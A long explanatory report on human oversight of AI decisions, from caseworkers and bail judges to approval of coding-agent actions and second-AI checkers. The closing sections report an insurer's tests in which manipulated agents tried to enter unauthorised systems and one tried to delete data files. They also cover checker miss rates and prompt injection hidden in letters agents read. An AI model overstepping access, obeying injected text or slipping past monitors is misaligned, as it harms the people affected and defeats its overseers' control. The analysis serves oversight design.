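Suppose a caseworker wants only to avoid blame. If the expected blame is the same for wrongly approving the AI's decision as for wrongly overriding it, the caseworker will override whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right, a threshold of 50%. If the agency checks every override but only one approval in ten, the penalties for the two mistakes stay the same, but the expected blame for a wrong approval falls to a tenth, and the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 91%. A caseworker who is 80% sure that the AI has wrongly refused a family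 would then sign the refusal. Real caseworkers also care about the family, but the agency should not make them act against their own interests to help a family. Checking approvals and overrides at the same rate would return the threshold to 50%.

Some governments want named individuals to answer for AI decisions. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* argues that legal risk leads companies to spend money on trained people with real authority. It cites Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, which bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that control AI. The argument is convincing for directors and senior managers, who can hire staff and slow the system down. A caseworker can do neither, so personal liability would give them another reason to agree with the AI.

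### Reasons for overrides but not for approvals

Requiring a written reason for an override but not for an approval makes approving the easier choice. Plan B allows 54 seconds per claim, so an override that also needs five minutes of writing takes more than six times as long as an approval. If a caseworker overrides the system on ten claims a day, the explanations take 50 minutes, which leaves 48 seconds for each of the day's 500 claims.

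Even so, asking caseworkers for their reasons helps senior staff find false overrides and can reveal a fault that several caseworkers have corrected separately. It also discourages favouritism, because a caseworker who turns refusals into payments for friends would have to invent an explanation each time.

The Platform Work Directive suggests a fairer rule, because the duty to give reasons depends on the decision's effect on the worker. A platform must explain in writing why it closed an account, whether or not the human decision-maker agreed with the software. The benefits agency could likewise require reasons for every refusal. Caseworkers could explain overrides in the claimant's favour by choosing from a short list, such as "missed document" or "wrong income period". The agency could ask for the same brief explanation on a random sample of approvals, which would also show whether caseworkers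 can say why they agreed.

### When a manager disagrees with the reviewer

A manager should be able to overrule a reviewer, since reviewers make mistakes and similar claimants should receive similar decisions. But if the manager restores the AI's refusal without opening the file, the final decision no longer rests on human review. The manager should therefore have to meet the same standard as the reviewer, which means examining the evidence and being competent to judge it. The record should list each person's opinion under their own name, so that nobody later attributes the refusal to a reviewer who opposed it.

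Telling staff to override less is different from overruling one decision, because an instruction to accept the AI's decision in all but exceptional cases reduces human review across the whole office. The agency should assess such an instruction as it would assess a cut in staff. A target for the number of overrides has the same effect, even if nobody calls it an instruction.

The agency could make the system easier to stop than to restart. Any caseworker might be allowed to hold one batch of letters for an hour, while restarting the AI after a fault would require agreement from a manager and a specialist who has checked the repair. A false alarm would then delay those letters by an hour. The agency can review each hold afterwards to keep repeated false alarms from becoming a burden, but it should not punish a caseworker whose reasonable concern turned out to be wrong.

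### A reviewer who only absorbs blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it but harms the operator, who may have had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. After both, public attention centred more on operators' errors than on the design of the systems they were using.

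On this view, adding a powerless reviewer can be worse than adding nobody. Claimants are no safer, the agency can point to a caseworker's signature, and the caseworker may lose their job over a decision they had 54 seconds to examine. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) adds that companies have rehired dismissed senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Contractors are easier to dismiss than employees, so they have more reason to avoid annoying the company.

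One reply is that operators sometimes deserve part of the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had working brakes and could have prevented the death, but was looking at a phone, which the US National Transportation Safety Board found to be the probable cause. The board also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company, so only the driver faced a criminal penalty, although both had contributed to the death. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

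Another reply is that nobody would answer for the decision without a named reviewer. This is a good reason to name somebody, but not necessarily the person with the least power. Under the AI Act and the GDPR, the organisation keeps its own duties whoever signs, and it can name a manager who sets the workload as easily as a caseworker who handles it.

Elish's argument is best read as a case for matching people's blame to their power over the outcome. It is fair to ask a plan B caseworker why they approved a claim with an obviously wrong date of birth on the screen. But if they missed a letter on page 30 of the file, the manager who allowed 54 seconds to read the file should explain.

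## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A caseworker with enough time, the whole file and full authority may still miss the AI's mistakes. Measuring how often this happens is difficult because it requires knowing which outputs were wrong and what would have happened without the reviewer. Findings from the available studies range from hotline workers making sound decisions despite faulty scores to judges doing worse than a coin toss when they overruled an algorithm for their own reasons.

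### Hotline workers and a faulty score

Since August 2016, staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score reflects the chance that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. Staff use the score and what the caller tells them to decide whether to send somebody to investigate.

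For a time, a programming fault made some of the scores wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. This created a test that researchers could never have set up deliberately with real children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 2016 and 2017 and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals.

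When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, but about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and to 15% in the second, which suggests staff had picked the right cases.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66% of all marked calls and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. Some of these mistakenly marked calls may have deserved a visit anyway, since the county investigated about 45% of all calls.

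The staff had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and could still see the correct values in the county's records. They had also done the job before the tool existed. The study could not separate the effects of these advantages, so it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

Staff may also not have noticed that any score was wrong, since deciding mainly from the call and the records would produce the same pattern. Deciding that way protects children just as well, but it is weaker evidence that people can judge an AI's output. The study also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the tool should have shown. Staff who made up for a missing record might still overlook a family that the tool had misjudged with complete and correct data.

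### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Other reviewers have done much worse even when they could see the original evidence. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The radiologists had the original image, just as the hotline staff had the original records. But the AI's suggestion was about that same image, and the radiologists had no separate source, like the phone call, to make them doubt it.

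The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites older flight-simulator studies with similar results. Pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts, in about 55% of the scenarios where they could have checked the necessary information. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that London police reviewing live facial recognition matches judged them to be correct at three times the true rate.

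Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to the research Green reviews. One reason may be that people have reasons to follow a recommendation besides believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases somebody on the algorithm's advice has a defence if that person commits a crime, and training on automation bias would not remove that incentive.

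### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Reviewers who often disagree with the AI are not simply approving its output, but their disagreements may still make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges used a version of the algorithm introduced in 2016, which added up points for factors such as age and past arrests, then recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended.

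The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from NBER, the research organisation that published the study.

A judge who releases few people will see few of them arrested again, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 out of 100 defendants, the study compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest.

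The judge will have detained some of those 80, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so lenient judges released people much like those whom strict judges detained. The study used the behaviour of these released people to estimate the missing outcomes. Without this step, the data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

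On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement but had about as many years of experience as the others, so an organisation can't find its best reviewers by seniority. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, which the algorithm ignored, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also easily swayed by unrelated events. After they handled the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the share of other defendants they released fell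 by up to about 12 percentage points.

Public pressure does not seem to help reviewers catch errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before an election and went back to normal soon after, but misconduct rates barely changed.

These results may understate how well human reviewers would do at a benefits agency. Bail judges must predict what a person will do, which even the best predictor will often get wrong, while a caseworker can check a claimant's earnings on a payslip. The judges also usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes.

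The agency could still compare its reviewers' results individually, as the study did. It might let caseworkers whose overrides usually prove right act alone, and ask the others to get a second opinion. Collecting enough cases would take time, since the study had on average about 610 per judge, of which only about 110 were overrides.

### People and AI together, and each alone

Laboratory experiments can measure how well people perform alone, how well the AI performs alone, and how well the two perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI. Both report differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. By convention,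 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older types of AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but a person and an AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. Results vary widely around these averages, and in the 2024 analysis they depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

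One experiment shows both patterns. Participants used the same screen for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject, and as a result many of their corrections made the answers worse.

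An organisation choosing between AI alone and people working with AI must first measure how well each performs, and few do. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other results can show that AI helped people, but not whether those people did better than the AI would have done alone.

In almost all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, which resembles plan B with more time. These experiments provide little evidence about plan A, in which people check a random sample, or about giving people and AI different parts of a task, which only three of them tried. In the 2026 analysis, this division of labour was associated with better results. The benefits agency could, for example, let the AI compare payslips with tax records and leave the medical letters to a caseworker.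 It would have to test this first, because something other than the division of labour might explain the better results.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from showing people the AI's reasons, whereas the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. These findings can all be true, because if the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people more willing to agree with it will raise their average accuracy while making them worse at catching its mistakes.

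The 2026 analysis also has limits. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the AI models it covers are older than those now in use.

### Whether reviewers reduce discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each participant made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of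 a loan to repay. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers had built these models earlier that year from the applicants' data, using a relatively simple method, and told participants which kind they had.

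The warning did not change how often people agreed with the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed its advice in 55% of cases, whether the advice was fair or discriminatory. Someone who tossed a coin between two applicants would agree with the AI about half the time, so this rate does not indicate blind obedience.

The fair AI reduced bias against women but not bias by nationality. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair AI to favor them. In a summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

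In the researchers' own tests, the generic models were right about 91–92% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, so participants who ignored the biased advice risked losing money. The experiment therefore measured whether people would give up earnings for fairness as well as whether they could recognise bias. Employees face the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

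Results from field studies are more mixed. In Allegheny County, introducing the tool did not significantly change racial gaps. The best bail judges were both fairer and more accurate than the algorithm. But Green cites other US studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time. A caseworker who reads a single refusal can't tell whether the AI refuses women more often than similar men. Somebody has to compare both the AI's decisions and the caseworkers' overrides across whole groups.

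### Whether people lose the skill

Reviewers need to know how to do the work they check, and they may forget if the AI does most of it. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspicious growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without it in the three months after.

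That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain part of it. The uncertainty range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

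| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was higher afterwards, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations and which patients they saw, so it does not show that the doctors had learned from the software. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

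The trial does not refute the Polish result either. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors had the software for some patients and not for others, while the Norwegian doctors lost it completely and may have gone back to their old habits. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had learned with the software later did better examinations than those who had trained without it, but there were only six of them.

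All these doctors kept examining patients themselves. A caseworker who only approves the AI's decisions gets much less practice and so could lose more skill. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular work without the AI, as pilots do when they fly by hand. The benefits agency could have each caseworker decide a few claims a week before seeing the AI's answer. That would keep their skills in use and show how often they disagree with the AI when it hasn't influenced them.

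### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to flag suspected fraud among unemployment claimants. MiDAS made many of the fraud findings without a human decision, and the state later had to reverse a large share of them. The state's review reportedly found a lower, but still high, error rate where staff had been involved.

The gap between the two rates may come from differences between the cases rather than from staff preventing mistakes, because nobody assigned the cases at random. For example, a system might accuse 500 people because they did not answer a letter and another 500 because their employer's records contradict their claim. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second are innocent, and staff handle only the second group, the error rate will be 90% without staff and 40% with them, even if staff approve every accusation unread.

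The bias could also lead the comparison to understate how much staff helped. If they received only the most confusing cases, they might have a high error rate despite doing good work. "Human involvement" is a broad category that can include anything from interviewing the claimant to forwarding a form.

An agency can test whether staff catch errors by choosing at random which of a system's accusations they must examine before those accusations take effect. If the examined accusations have a lower error rate than the rest, the staff's review is the likely reason. If their error rate is still high, the fault may lie in the rule that staff have to apply, as it partly did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

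### Green's argument for proof before adoption

Green read 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. The conclusion is that most of them rely on an ability that people have not been shown to possess. The argument runs as follows:

1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
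3. The condition therefore makes an algorithm look safe without making it so, and moves the blame for its mistakes to the staff who use it.

Green's clearest example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court was worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to consider the score when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, all the court's worries still apply.

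Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology shifted the blame to the investigators. But the chief's department had chosen to use the system, which the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is reliable and that the decision suits one. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of individual judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. They could leave most of the decision to the algorithm when it is reliable and little judgement is needed. In cases between these two, people would go on deciding alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

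Under Green's proposal, if the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it would also have to test how well they do so, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval for surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however well people oversee them.

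Under this rule, the benefits agency could not start plan B on the assumption that a 54-second check catches errors. It would first have to plant some errors and count how many the caseworkers found. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly demand that anyone who advertises a "human in the loop" say what effect the person has and provide evidence for it.

### Replies to Green

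Some defend human review for reasons other than catching errors. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) say that it can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, though they accept that people often oversee AI badly. Corrêa, at KU Leuven in Belgium, points out that assigning oversight to particular people can make someone answerable for the system. Claimants also need someone to explain a refusal and hear an appeal.

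These are good reasons to give claimants access to a person, but they don't justify assuming in a risk assessment that this person will catch half of the AI's errors. Green also doubts the value of appeals, because many people lack the knowledge or means to bring one.

Another reply is that better working conditions make better reviewers. Allegheny County's staff, who had the original records and information of their own, coped well with the faulty scores. Green mentions experiments in which people did better when they had to form a preliminary view before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Green accepts that such measures can help but doubts they can solve the problem, because organisations usually adopt an algorithm that outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check it. The bail study supports this doubt for most judges, though a tenth managed the task.

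People with AI do better than people alone in most experiments, so an agency that keeps its old process for two more years while it gathers evidence may keep making mistakes that the AI would have prevented. Nobody required such evidence for the old process either. A staged trial with full human review in the early stages can meet much of Green's demand for proof first without that delay.

Green suggests starting the tests with members of the public on online platforms because this is quick and cheap. But in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. An agency that stopped after a poor result with crowdworkers might therefore reject a tool that its own caseworkers could use well.

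The main disagreement is about what to assume when there is no evidence. Green would assume that oversight fails until somebody shows it works. That is the safer assumption when an agency wants to use oversight to justify a system it would otherwise reject. It is less compelling when the AI is already more accurate than the staff it would replace, because the case for using the AI then does not depend on the reviewers.

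### What changes as AI gets more accurate

The table shows how false overrides begin to outnumber corrected errors as an AI improves. In this hypothetical example, reviewers check 1,000 decisions. They catch half of the AI's errors and wrongly override 0.5% of its correct decisions, however accurate it is.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | False overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Wrong decisions left |
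|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 5 | 81% | 25 |
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 | 9% | 5.5 |

The reviewers are equally careful in every row. But when the AI makes only one mistake in 1,000 decisions, more than nine in ten of their overrides are wrong, and claimants would receive fewer wrong decisions without the overrides. Reviewers may respond by overriding less often, which would mean fewer wrong overrides but probably also fewer errors caught.

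Reviewers would also get less practice at catching errors if the AI were more accurate. A caseworker who reads 50 files a day sees two errors a day if the AI is wrong 4% of the time, but only one every 20 working days if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. After a month of correct decisions, it is hard to read the next file as if it might contain an error.

The remaining errors may also be harder to see if a new version of the AI stops making obvious mistakes but still overlooks letters deep in the file. The agency should therefore update its planted errors with every new version to match the kinds of mistake that version makes.

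On some tasks, AI systems are now clearly more accurate than their human reviewers. The World Economic Forum article reports that human experts correctly answer about 65% of a set of doctoral-level science questions, while GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023 and the leading model in 2026 scored about 94%. If an expert overrode the 2026 model every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall to about 65%.

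The 2024 meta-analysis found that when an AI was better than people at a task, people using it did worse than the AI alone but much better than they did without it. In the hotel-review task, their accuracy rose from 55% to 69%. Wilson and colleagues infer from the analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but it does not show that. Replacing a weak AI with a strong one can widen the gap between the AI's performance alone and its performance with a human, while still improving the decisions that people receive.

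None of the field studies tested people reviewing output from the strongest current models. The child-welfare and bail tools both date from 2016, and the Joint Research Centre built its models in 2023. Newer AI may produce errors that are harder to recognise, but it could also help reviewers by citing the page that supports each statement.

A human reviewer's advantage over the AI should last longer if it comes from information the AI lacks than if it comes from better judgement about the same file. The hotline staff had heard the caller, and the best bail judges paid attention to circumstances that the algorithm left out. The benefits agency's two caseworkers might therefore achieve more by phoning claimants whose records conflict than by rereading documents the AI has already processed.

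## Oversight when AI agents act too often for case-by-case review

An AI agent uses tools to act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages, and chooses many of the steps itself. Suppose the benefits agency adopts an agent that reads the post, updates records, asks employers for payslips, changes payments and writes to claimants. If each of the day's 1,000 claims takes 40 actions, the agent takes 40,000 actions a day. The two caseworkers still have 900 minutes between them, which leaves 1.35 seconds to review each action, about as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial.

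Hiring more caseworkers would not fully solve the problem, because the harm may not come from a single decision that someone could review. Suppose the agent misreads a claimant's new house number. It sends a routine request for payslips to the wrong address, sends a reminder two weeks later, suspends the payment when nobody answers, and then closes the claim. Every step after the misreading follows the agency's rules. A caseworker who had to approve the closure would see two unanswered letters and agree. The mistake was in the address update, which hardly anyone would think worth checking.

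Small error rates also add up over a long chain of actions. If the agent takes 40 actions per claim, gets 999 in 1,000 right, and its errors are independent, about 4% of claims will contain at least one error (1 − 0.999^40).

### What happens when people approve every step

The best data come from programming, where agents spread first. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask developers for approval by default before running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

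Anthropic therefore ran what amounts to a planted-error test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if frequent requests train people to accept them.

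The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so real users may do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

The same users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes for a whole task, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Many of those rejections probably concern taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. Plans arrive less often than permission requests, and they describe something the user cares about.

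### How often people let agents run without asking

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Some of the increase may come from people setting up the product the way they had wanted it from the start.

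By June, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second AI checks each action, the default for new sessions on most subscription plans. Developers who accept the default now see a permission request only when something goes wrong.

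Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. The reasons for interrupting, which an AI inferred from a sample of interruptions, only partly support this interpretation. The most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons are stronger evidence that people steer agents towards the result they want than that they would notice a harmful action.

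Agents also tend to get less supervision when their work is harder. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, which many kinds of agent use, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. All these figures cover one company's models, and an AI classified the data. The February study also ended before agents became as capable as they are now.

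### Three replacements for case-by-case review

An organisation that stops checking every action can have people review only at a few important points, restrict the agent in advance and monitor it, or have another AI do the checking. Each choice changes who reviews what, how a case reaches a person, and what that person can overrule. The table shows how the benefits agency might set up each option.

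| | Approval for high-stakes actions | Limits, monitoring and a stop control | A second AI as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review requirement | A caseworker approves every action on a list, such as ending a payment, before it happens | Staff approve no permitted action, but watch the totals and read a sample afterwards | The second AI checks every action, and people read the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest |
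| Escalation path | The agent pauses the claim and asks; if nobody answers, the payment continues | An alarm, such as twice the usual number of suspensions, reaches a duty manager within minutes | A doubtful action goes to a caseworker with the second AI's reason for blocking it |
| Override authority | The caseworker can refuse or change the action | The duty manager can narrow the agent's permissions or stop it | The caseworker can overrule either AI on one claim; only a manager can switch off the second AI, and the agent stops with it |

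### Approval only where the stakes are high

The best argument for this arrangement is that it gives people enough time to review the actions that matter. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate the agency's agent would take 320 irreversible actions a day, and the caseworkers would have almost three minutes for each instead of 1.35 seconds.

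The agency can't assume that percentage applies to its own agent, because about half of the actions in the study were software engineering, where a developer can often undo a change. If every benefit claim ends with a letter and a payment, the agent takes 2,000 actions a day that are hard to take back, which leaves 27 seconds to review each. The agency would also have to select actions for review by how much is at stake. If it required approval only for ending or reducing a payment, and that happened 100 times a day, reviewers could spend the full nine minutes on each case.

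The main weakness is that a serious error can begin with an action that is not on the list, such as getting a house number wrong. The agency can reduce this risk by showing the caseworker the original letter with the address and every action that led to the request, not just the last one. It can also apply limits to totals. A rule that requires approval for any payment above €1,000 should count ten payments of €100 to the same person as €1,000.

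Somebody will also want to shorten the list once the requests become a nuisance. Removing an action from it reduces human review, so the agency should assess each removal as it would assess moving a caseworker to other duties.

### Limits, monitoring and a stop control

Limits on what an agent can do work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent with no access to the payment system can't make a wrong payment, no matter how many requests a tired caseworker approves without checking. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe this as a move from access control to action control. Traditional rules govern which data a person or program may see. An agent also needs rules about which tools it may use and what it may do with them, enforced at the moment it acts.

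Limits also let an organisation calculate its worst case. If the agent can make at most *r* changes an hour, each change can cost at most *L*, and it takes *t* hours to notice a fault and stop the agent, the loss cannot exceed

*r* × *L* × *t*

Suppose an agent is allowed to change 60 payments an hour by up to €200 each. If it goes wrong and the duty manager stops it within half an hour, the agency can lose at most €6,000. If it goes wrong at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agency can lose up to €768,000. An agency that can't staff a night shift can get much of the same protection by blocking the agent's payment changes at night.

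The American broker Knight Capital had no such limit on 1 August 2012, when its faulty trading software sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, automated emails had flagged an error before trading began, but staff did not act on them, and no control tied the firm's orders to the capital it could afford to risk. The software followed fixed rules, but an AI agent with the same access could do as much damage just as quickly.

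This approach protects people only from the harms that its designers foresaw. The misdirected letters to the claimant would not break a limit or trigger an alarm, because one closed claim does not affect the totals. Designers may also be wrong about what a limit prevents, so they have to test it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports a case study from a large life insurer in which testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

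A stop control also does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has cancelled a claimant's old payment but not yet started the new one, stopping it leaves the claimant with nothing. Reaching a safe state therefore requires finishing or undoing half-completed tasks, which in turn requires a record of what the agent did. In comments to international regulators, JPMorgan Chase calls the ability to attribute actions to a particular agent foundational to other preventive controls. Stephen T, who responded to the same consultation as an individual, wants firms to set a maximum time between the decision to stop a high-risk agent and its full deactivation, and to test whether they meet it.

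### A second AI that reviews the first

An AI reviewer can read every action. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker used in auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

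Anthropic sells this product, and its results don't include how often the checker blocks safe actions. Any organisation would need that number, because a checker could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. The payroll company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

The evidence from ordinary use is less conclusive than the evidence from the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Those sessions would then contain more harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

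Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still lets through 11% of dangerous actions. Willison worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, which for the benefits agency would include every letter and email from the public. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the checker with synthetic attacks designed to find its weak points, the checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

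The main weakness of an AI reviewer is that nobody may notice what it misses. In the experiment, the checker allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, or 11%, and the testers refused only six of these. They refused 137 of the 937 that the checker blocked, so they were about three times as likely to catch a command that the checker also caught. Having a person click through the same requests as the checker would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some dangerous commands seem to be hard for both people and the checker to recognise.

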